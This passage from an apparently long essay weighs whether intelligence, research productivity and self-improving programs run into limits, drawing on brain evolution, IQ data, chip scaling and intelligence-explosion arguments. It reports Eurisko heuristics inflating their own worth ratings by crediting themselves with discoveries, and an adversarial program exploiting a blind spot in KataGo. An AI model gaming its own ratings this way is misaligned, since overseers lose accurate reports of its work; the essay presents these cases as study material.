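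Size also slows a brain down. If its volume doubles, the distances within it grow by about 26%, and signals take that much longer to cross. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but a fibre that is 26% thicker has a 59% larger cross-section, so the wiring leaves less room for the cells it connects. Doubling the number of neurons would also quadruple the number of fibres if each neuron stayed linked to the same share of the others. In practice, larger brains link each neuron to a smaller share, and their regions work more independently.

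In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that many mental abilities have a best level, beyond which any increase does harm for reasons unrelated to brain size. Stimulant drugs often help people who have trouble paying attention, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. A driver who concentrated completely on one thing, for example, would miss everything else. Memory can also be too strong. People with post-traumatic stress disorder suffer because they remember too vividly, and someone who retained every detail of every face might find it harder to recognise a friend with a new haircut.

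These trade-offs explain why simple enhancements often disappoint, but they don't impose a general ceiling on intelligence. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) recommends asking why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. Sometimes there is a good answer. The enhancement may have had a drawback that no longer matters, such as needing more food. Evolution also selects for having descendants, which is different from being clever. Or the better design may have been impossible to reach by small steps that each had to work.

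*Why did the human brain size evolve?* presents a mathematical model intended to quantify the costs. The model reproduces the growth of human brains over about 2.8 million years fairly well, then produces a small decrease of about 20 grams, although no maximum size was built in. But the decrease begins about 180,000 years ago, much too early to match the evidence from skulls.

### Rising and falling IQ scores

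Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many industrial countries during the 20th century. This rise, called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, was far too fast for evolution to explain. In several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, scores later stopped rising and began to fall.

One explanation for the fall was that less able parents were having more children. Another was that something had changed for everybody, such as schooling or how young people spent their time. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) distinguished between these explanations by comparing brothers born from 1962 to 1991. They could do this because Norway tested young men for military service at 18 or 19, and its registers record who their parents were.

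Comparing brothers can help show why average scores fell. If the cause was that more children came from low-scoring families, younger brothers would have no reason to score worse than older ones. If conditions had changed for everyone, younger brothers would score worse too. The comparison has to allow for birth order, since later-born brothers tend to score slightly lower in any decade.

Norwegian men's IQ scores rose until the cohort born in 1975 and then declined. Press reports put the decline at about seven points per generation, which would be three or four points over the 16 years of births recorded after the peak. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise, turning point and fall using only differences between brothers. In their summary for general readers, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), they add that men with low scores had fewer children than other men. They conclude that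 the causes were environmental and that any genetic effect over these years was negligible, but they could not tell from their data which environmental causes were responsible.

Test scores are strong evidence about who scored lower and when, but weaker evidence about intelligence. If scores rose three points a decade, the average person of 1920 would score about 70 by today's standards, which is around the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and it is implausible that half the population was disabled. Gains were largest on abstract pattern puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so Flynn argued that people had mainly become more used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, which modern schools and jobs constantly require.

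A fall in scores calls for the same caution. Norway's test combined arithmetic, word similarities and patterns of figures. If schools spent less time on arithmetic drill, the total could drop even if young men reasoned as well as before. Conversable Economist (2019), a blog, also relays the point that a population might get worse at the most abstract level of reasoning while getting better at the more concrete level below it. A test of only one level would miss the change in the other.

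In Norway, a measured ability did level off and then decline. This reversal appeared within families and took less than a generation, so it can't have marked a biological limit on the human mind. Different schooling or habits might raise scores again.

### Abilities that peak at different ages

Everyone's cognitive abilities level off eventually, but different abilities do so at different ages. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine (2015) gave short online tests to 48,537 people and compared the results with older data from standard IQ and memory tests. Raw speed peaked soon after school, while vocabulary kept growing past the usual retirement age. Hartshorne told MIT News, in *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, that people probably have no single age at which they peak on most things.

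Other researchers have found much the same order with different tests. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* uses the norms of the latest edition of the Wechsler adult IQ test. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* estimates how three abilities change across the lifespan.

| Ability | Peak in Hartshorne and Germine's data | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 18 to 19 | Declines steadily from the early twenties (*Cognitive Aging Revisited*) |
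| Short-term or working memory | Levels off at about 25, falls from about 35 | 34 (*Longitudinal Modeling*) |
| Reading other people's emotions | Forties or fifties | – |
| Vocabulary and verbal skill | Late sixties or early seventies | 45 to 54, then fairly stable to the early seventies (*Cognitive Aging Revisited*) |

Hartshorne and Germine tested people of different ages at one time and did not follow the same people as they aged. If scores rise by three points a decade through the Flynn effect, 60-year-olds will score about 12 points below 20-year-olds even if nobody declines. A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog (2015) also pointed out that an average can peak at an age when few individuals do. One group might peak at ten while another keeps improving until 70.

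Studies that follow people over time also find that abilities decline at different ages. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled data on 14,389 adults. Attention, language and the ability to plan and switch between tasks began to decline in the early thirties, but memory did not clearly decline until after 50. This is later than the table shows for memory, perhaps because the tests measured a different kind of memory.

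Some of these peaks may reflect when people leave education rather than biology. In *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*, people whose education ended with high school did best at about 17, and people with a bachelor's degree did best at about 22, roughly the ages at which each group graduated. Part of the later decline may therefore come from people no longer practising.

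The difference between speed and vocabulary matters more here than the exact ages. A historian of 60 thinks more slowly than she did at 20 but is almost certainly a better historian, because she has had 40 more years to learn. Her capacity to process information levelled off long before her knowledge did. But she will eventually die, and her students will have to build up their own knowledge, starting from textbooks.

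### Top earners and the very able

If more intelligence brought no further benefit above some level, there would be little reason to expect much from machines that exceeded it. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems at first to show such a limit. The study matched the conscription test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned slightly less.

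This result shows that extremely well-paid men are no cleverer on average than very well-paid men, but extra ability could still raise pay at the top. Suppose each extra IQ point raises anyone's pay by 1%, and that one person in 100, regardless of ability, also happens to enter a business that pays 20 times as much. Nearly all the top earners will be people in that business, and their average ability will be ordinary, even though an extra IQ point would still raise each one's pay by 1%.

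In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris tested whether the link between cognitive ability in youth and later education, work, health and social life weakens at high levels of ability. They used data on 48,558 people from four large British and American studies. They found no level at which more ability stopped helping, and no real harm from very high ability. For most outcomes, the relationship was either close to a straight line or almost absent.

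A sample of that size contains only about 50 people from the top 0.1%, too few to show much about the extremes. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, has better evidence on them. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds, which was hard enough to separate children who would all have had nearly full marks on a test for their own age. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and others then followed them for decades. Even within the top 1%, those in the highest quarter later had more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than those in the lowest quarter.

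Some of this could be due to opportunity, since a child with a very high score may attract better teachers and universities. But when researchers compared people with similar degrees from similar universities, those with higher childhood scores still produced more patents and papers. So the evidence suggests that, within the human range, more ability keeps helping, at least in science and engineering. The Swedish plateau mostly reflects how societies distribute very high pay.

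Human intelligence may also be able to rise above its present range. Test performance depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. If there were 1,000 such genes, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that were equally common, the average person, who carries two copies of each gene, would have 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000. Someone whose genes put them in the top one in 30,000 would have only about 1,090. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used this kind of reasoning to argue that human genetics allows for far more intelligence than anyone has ever had. His argument assumes that the effects keep adding up well beyond the range in which they have been measured, and Hills and Hertwig's trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that they would do so indefinitely.

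### How far the comparison with machines holds

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* counts evolution among the feedback loops that ran into limits. A fitter species has a larger population and therefore more helpful mutations, and evolution can even improve its own machinery, such as mutation rates and mate choice, but no biological singularity followed. The essay also takes the Earth's continued existence in its present form as proof that no such loop has ever run completely out of control, though it grants that AI could be the first.

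That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because we could not have observed a runaway process that wiped out everyone able to think about the question. A feedback loop that eventually stops can also produce large changes first. Human brains tripled in size in about two million years, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models one way this might have happened. Larger brains could store more of what other people knew, and the more there was to learn, the more useful a large brain became. Under some conditions in the model, this loop reinforces itself and accelerates.

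Human knowledge kept growing after brain size stopped increasing, at least 300,000 years ago. For most of that time it grew so slowly that a toolmaker could have used much the same methods as his distant ancestors. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago, and modern science only a few centuries ago. People with roughly the same brains went from stone tools to spacecraft because there were more of them, they specialised, and each generation inherited what the last had written down.

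Anyone who expects progress to end once individual minds level off has to explain the progress of the last 12,000 years. But that progress doesn't show that minds can be improved, since they mostly weren't, and the long, slow period before it shows that capable minds can achieve little for a very long time.

Most of the constraints on brains have no close equivalent in a computer. The size of a data centre isn't limited by the width of a pelvis, and it can draw tens of millions of times as much power as a brain. Its signals also travel much faster. AI designers select directly for ability, whereas evolution kept only the abilities that led to more offspring. Unlike the historian's students, a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the old one had learned.

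The trade-offs between abilities carry over better to machines. Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a system tuned for speed may be less accurate. But an engineer can keep both versions and use each for what it does well, which a person with one brain can't do.

Another possible parallel between brains and machines is that improvement stops when it is no longer worth the resources. Brains seem to have stopped growing when a bigger brain was no longer worth the extra food, and a company might stop building more capable systems when the added ability no longer earned back the cost of the chips and electricity. Progress would then stop even though greater intelligence was still possible, but only until prices changed. A bigger brain became worth having again when our ancestors found an easier way to get energy,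 probably by cooking, and cheaper computing could do the same for more capable machines.

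## Diminishing returns in research and computing

Human knowledge kept growing after brains stopped getting bigger, partly because a growing number of people worked on it. If each extra researcher achieves less than the last, progress could slow once the number of researchers stops growing. Economists have tried to measure how much progress a given amount of research produces, and computer chips are their clearest example.

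### Measuring research effort and output

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 35% a year, and it later takes 18,000 to match that rate, research productivity has fallen 18-fold. Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested that assumption.

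"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing a year's research spending by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This estimate includes spending on equipment as well as salaries, and it should give less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. The paper usually measures research output as the percentage improvement in a technology.

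The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% a year, a roughly three-million-fold increase. The paper measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. This effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 gives the same 18-fold figure.

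The fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under narrower or broader definitions of whose research counts. For Intel alone, it is 347-fold. One possibility, raised on the blog Nintil, is that Intel got worse at research. A likelier explanation is that Intel was only three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so almost any later budget looks enormous by comparison.

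In the chip data, research productivity falls by about 13% each time the transistor count doubles. By a rough calculation, if the industry had kept the same number of researchers as in 1971, growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Chips would then have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of three million times as many. That is still a great deal of progress, with no sign of a limit, but most of the actual improvement came from hiring more researchers.

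### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every area they studied. In the table below, the exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. They did not estimate β for medicine, where they measured output in new drugs or years of life saved instead of percentages.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
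|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

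The crop figures cover only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues included research on pesticides and other crop protection, they found that the productivity of cotton research rose by 1.3% a year. Research in a field can also apparently get easier before it gets harder. For each published cancer trial, the years of life saved per 100,000 people rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

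Evidence from single fields could be misleading if researchers keep opening new ones. Steam engines stopped improving much, for example, but engineers then turned to electricity. Economy-wide figures include such switches. Across the US economy, research productivity still halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

The last column shows that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case with an estimate, contrary to the usual impression. Their research productivity fell quickly because the industry hired so quickly. Each doubling of transistors made further progress only about 15% harder, whereas a doubling of productivity in the whole economy made it more than ten times harder.

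### Objections to the measurements

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues mainly object to the use of the word "idea". If a good idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip rather than a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger by the end of that period. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine, and so can't properly compare the cases.

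Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. This is a good objection to the claim that the world is running out of ideas. But the effort needed for one more doubling of transistors rose 18-fold under any definition of an idea, and anyone forecasting further doublings has to account for that.

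Research productivity may also have fallen because the average researcher became less able as more people entered the field. Suppose the best 1,000 people in a field produce ten ideas each, and the next 1,000 to join produce five each. Average output falls from 10 to 7.5 even though ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this accounts for a substantial part of the fall in research productivity. Using data on earnings, they estimate that the average ability of researchers dropped a good deal as the research sector expanded. They treat the effect as transitional, which would make the long-run outlook for research better than the raw trend suggests.

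Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages to try to deal with this, so the dispute is partly about whether pay reflects research ability well enough. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the record gives too pessimistic a picture of AI in this respect, because the ten-thousandth copy of an AI researcher is exactly as able as the first. Crowding, which Bloom and colleagues leave out of their main estimates, could also explain part of the fall. If doubling the workforce raised its output by only 68%, the fall for chips would be about 9-fold instead of 18-fold.

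*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that firms now get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that a firm's patents still correlate with its productivity growth about as closely as before. The growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are a questionable measure of ideas, since firms may be patenting smaller inventions. But if the problem is in markets, slow economic growth is weak evidence about how quickly a machine could make discoveries.

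### Whether science has become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used a measure called the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite. If later authors cite a paper but none of the work it was based on, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have built on it. The formula is

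CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. A paper with a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2 scores 0.4, and the highest possible score is 1. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) traces the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, then b and c are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. In the database the critique examines, 97% of papers with perfect scores have no listed references, although most of the original documents contain some. Such records were more common in the early years. If they made up 40% of papers in one year and 5% in a later year, and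 all other papers scored zero, the average would fall from 0.40 to 0.05 without any change in science.

The problem affects other databases too. *Dimensions* (2023), a study of the publication database of that name, reproduced the decline but found that 13 million publications had no references in the database because it had never received the necessary information.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a reply defending the original result, reports that the decline remains when every work without references is excluded, even in the critics' own data. It also reports that the critics' statistical model, which tries to correct for such works, shows a significant decline in both papers and patents. So some decline seems likely, but the size originally reported is hard to trust.

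Even a real decline in disruptiveness might have little to do with the difficulty of discovery. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later author is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references, which lowers the paper's disruptiveness score. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works each year had stayed roughly constant. Since far more papers are now published, this resembles the chip industry's steady output from a growing workforce, and it does not mean that knowledge has stopped growing.

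### Faster chips give way to parallel ones

One important measure in computing did level off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller and lower its voltage by 30%. The transistor takes up half the area, switches about 40% faster and uses half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many of these faster transistors without getting any hotter. By following this rule, called Dennard scaling, the industry made computers faster for about three decades.

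Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor running 40% faster uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many of them produces twice the heat.

Intel's first processor ran at 740,000 clock cycles a second in 1971, and its fastest desktop processor of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, about 5,000 times faster. Twenty years later, the company's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 billion in short bursts, only about 60% faster. An H100 runs at less than half the clock speed of the 2004 processor.

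The H100 is nevertheless far more powerful, because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip. They used the extra transistors to build several processors side by side and, in chips like the H100, nearly 17,000 small arithmetic units. Someone who judged computers by clock speed would have reported a plateau in 2004 and missed most of the later improvement.

Parallel chips have a limit of their own, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a fraction p of a task can be divided among N processors and the rest has to run one step at a time, the task runs faster by a factor of

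1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Processors | Speed-up if 95% is parallel | Speed-up if 99% is parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

If a task takes 20 hours on one processor and 95% of the work can run in parallel, adding processors cannot shorten the remaining hour, so the task can never run more than 20 times faster.

In practice, the limit often matters less than the table suggests. In 1988 John Gustafson argued that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. A weather forecaster, for example, uses the extra processors to divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes, which adds mostly parallel work. Neural networks also suit parallel chips well, because they rely on multiplying large matrices, which involves huge numbers of independent multiplications.

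The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If AI did 95% of the work instantly but people took as long as before on the rest, the project would finish at most 20 times faster. That limit would rise if someone automated part of the remaining 5%.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. By its own figures, the new process fits about 15% more circuitry onto the same area than the version it had begun mass-producing two years earlier, and uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Under Moore's law, density would have risen 100% over those two years. TSMC's memory cells have improved even less, hardly shrinking between its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations.

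Complete AI processors have improved faster than this. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and its Rubin design for 2026 has 336 billion, a little more than two doublings in four years, which is close to the old trend. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 is a single piece. Each piece in Rubin has at most 168 billion transistors, or about one doubling in four years.

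Using more silicon also takes more power. The B200, from the generation between these two, performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100 but needs about 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it is only about 1.6 times as energy-efficient. Nvidia advertises much larger gains, partly because newer chips can work with four-bit numbers. Using fewer bits saves energy if the AI system still works well, but engineers can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

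Progress in chips has slowed on the oldest measure but continued on others, at a rising cost. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. Rising costs could stop progress before physical limits do, although demand for AI has so far made the spending worthwhile.

### The case that difficulty will win

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Kurzweil's prediction that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years. They argued that research meets a "complexity brake" as it becomes more difficult. Their example was that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes. They thought this would keep human-level AI well out of reach in 2045, the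 year of Kurzweil's forecast.

The evidence for diminishing returns in research is fairly good. Research productivity has fallen, and the economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, as one would expect if newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

The argument is weaker on why this should hold back AI. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought the necessary software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Much of his case concerned how slowly brain science was moving, but developers have since made enormous progress by training neural networks from scratch, with very little new knowledge of the brain. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves also suppose that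 a singularity "might one day occur", but only after a very long time.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more general argument in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that the environment currently limits us more than the brain does. His closest real example of a self-improving system is science, since its discoveries provide tools for making more discoveries. He thought physics had achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite far more physicists and much better instruments. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to keep growing linearly.

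Chollet is right that a loop of improvement does not guarantee acceleration, and his point about the environment applies to any system that has to wait for experiments. But his claim that progress is linear depends on how we rate discoveries in physics, and transistor counts grew exponentially for more than 40 years.

The idea that rising difficulty cancels rising effort is also flawed. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, the rate of progress equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. For chips, effort grew by about 7% a year and β is 0.2, which gives progress of 35% a year. Progress was steady because the workforce grew steadily, but the equation doesn't limit how fast the workforce can grow. If AI doubled the effective workforce every year, transistor counts would double five times a year until something else, such as the time it takes to build a factory, limited their growth.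 The whole economy has a much larger β, so productivity would double only about every three and a half years, which is still many times faster than it does now.

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It argues that growth has mostly sped up over the long run and treats the slowdown of the last 50 years as the exception.

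Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes, calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be quite right, because by the same calculation the team could never have built the first AI. If the team, with an intelligence of 1, built a mind of 2, that mind could build one of about 2.8 in the same time, and the next would reach about 3.4. Later generations would approach 4 but never pass it. Naam's assumption therefore produces a ceiling if every generation starts from nothing and gets equal time, but not if each can build on the last one's work.

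### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He argues that the historical record leaves out this kind of self-improvement, which is what matters most. Farming, science and computers all brought large returns, he says, but nobody could reinvest them in a bigger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could do all three, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

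He illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod a few inches at a time, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off after each pull. Fermi then told them to pull it out another twelve inches and predicted that the number would keep rising. He was right. Each neutron now led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just above the threshold of one, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team stopped it.

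Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and uranium proves nothing about minds. But the reactor shows that a series of real plateaus can be a bad guide to what happens after a small change. Fermi could make his prediction because he understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking nearly as well.

He also describes the opposite possibility, an "intelligence fizzle", in which useful output rises only with the logarithm of effort. With 1,000 units of effort, a system gains about 6.91 units of ability. If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Based on human evolution, he thinks returns are much better than that. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he responds to Chollet's complaint that people treat intelligence as an almost supernatural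 power. He says this is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's point of view.

The main point of Yudkowsky's reply is correct. Chip designers in 2014 had essentially the same brains as those in 1971, so the 18-fold fall measures the effect of a problem getting harder while the people working on it get no cleverer.

But chip research did have some feedback. Intel's engineers drew the circuits of its first processor by hand, and by 2014 software running on earlier chips was arranging billions of transistors. Productivity fell despite this help. Pessimists can reasonably take that as evidence of strong diminishing returns. Amdahl's law suggests another explanation, that people still had to make the important decisions, which limited the gains from speeding up everything else. The historical record cannot separate these explanations, because nobody has yet taken people out of the process.

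If AI took over all the research and each doubling of chip density doubled the amount of research it could do, then with the estimated β of 0.2, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before. With the economy's β of 3.4, each would take more than five times as long as the one before.

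## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

Nobody has yet taken people out of chip research, but programmers have run smaller loops of self-improvement since the 1970s. Some programs edited their own rules, and others played against themselves, learned from their own writing or rewrote their own code. Most improved quickly and then levelled off, and in many cases researchers could work out why.

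### How Eurisko ran dry

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about 100 concepts from set theory and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any promising idea. It went on to derive counting numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number has only one set of prime factors, which mathematicians already knew. After that it found less and less, which Lenat attributed to its heuristics being better suited to sets than to numbers. AM could not write new heuristics.

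His next program, Eurisko, could change its own heuristics. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with separate entries for when to use it, what it did and how well it had worked. One heuristic could therefore broaden, narrow or delete another. Each heuristic had a "worth" that rose when it led to something valuable, and Eurisko used those with the highest worth most often.

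Eurisko's best-known success came in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under long and complicated rules. Eurisko fought thousands of simulated battles overnight, and Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. Their fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's new fleet won again. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

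Eurisko also found ways to raise its ratings without achieving anything. One heuristic gained a very high worth rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics credited with each valuable discovery. Another began deleting heuristics written by the program, on the basis that they were worse than Lenat's. The program had also written this heuristic, which was among the first deleted.

In "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's success to the language it used. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that the result was often another meaningful idea. For example, AM had a rule for testing whether two lists were identical. Removing one part of it left a test of whether they had the same length, which is nearly the idea of a number.

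This stops working as definitions grow. If each altered part has an even chance of making sense, a change to three parts works one time in eight, but a change to 20 parts works about one time in a million. Eurisko's format postponed the problem by dividing heuristics into short entries, but Lenat had designed that format himself. He later decided that the deeper problem was a lack of ordinary knowledge about the world, and he spent most of his remaining career on Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand. Eurisko's plateau therefore reflects the format and knowledge it started with, and is weak evidence about programs that start with far more.

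### The compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a neater example of self-improvement that stops in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces very fast programs, but has only an old, poor compiler to translate it with. The new compiler will work correctly but slowly. If it then translates its own code, the result is a version that also runs fast. Repeating the step brings no further improvement, because both versions come from the same code and so produce the same output.

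Programmers rely on this when they build GCC, a widely used compiler. The standard procedure is to have GCC compile itself repeatedly and compare the last two results. Any difference between them is a sign of a bug.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that optimises code and is run on itself. It might become perhaps 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, a combined gain of less than 24%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. Further gains are possible if the optimiser works to a time limit, because a faster copy can do more searching in the same time.

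The comparison with a compiler holds for any loop that carries out the same ideas more efficiently, but not for a system that can replace those ideas. A compiler must preserve what a program does, whereas a designer of AI systems can change it. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so several times. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

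### Game programs near perfect play

A program can get better at a game without new ideas from people, because the rules decide who has won. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began by playing random chess moves against itself. After each batch of games, it adjusted its neural network to predict the results better and to favour the moves its search had preferred. Because the program was its own opponent, the games got harder as it improved. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and learning by trial and error, attributes faster training to this gradual increase in difficulty.

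AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours and 300,000 steps of training. Another 400,000 steps added very little to its rating. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

The curve in chess could have flattened because of the size of the network, the training method or the game itself. Andy Jones examined simpler cases in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), training programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On a given board, the Elo rating rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computation until it leveled off at perfect play. Bigger boards required more computation to reach that level. Before the rating leveled off, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three.

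Chess programs gain less from each doubling of thinking time as they get stronger. In 2016 the tester Andreas Strangmüller published matches in which the program Komodo played a copy of itself that had half as much time. In the fastest games, the extra time was worth about 144 Elo points. After seven more doublings it was worth about 51, and the share of drawn games had risen from about half to roughly three-quarters.

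Draws make these results hard to interpret. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect programs will draw almost every game and have almost the same rating, even if one does far more computing. Organisers of computer tournaments reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. This makes differences between programs visible again, but it doesn't change the limit on how well a program can play.

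A program can stop improving in self-play and still have large faults. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 90% of its games against KataGo, often by letting KataGo surround one of its groups and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. A good amateur could learn to win the same way. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting the fault, because its opponent had the same fault.

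### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, he noted that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially. He suggested that an exponential rise in a machine's intelligence might likewise bring only a linear rise in its skill at designing machines.

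If I is intelligence and T is time, his assumption is

dI/dt = k log I

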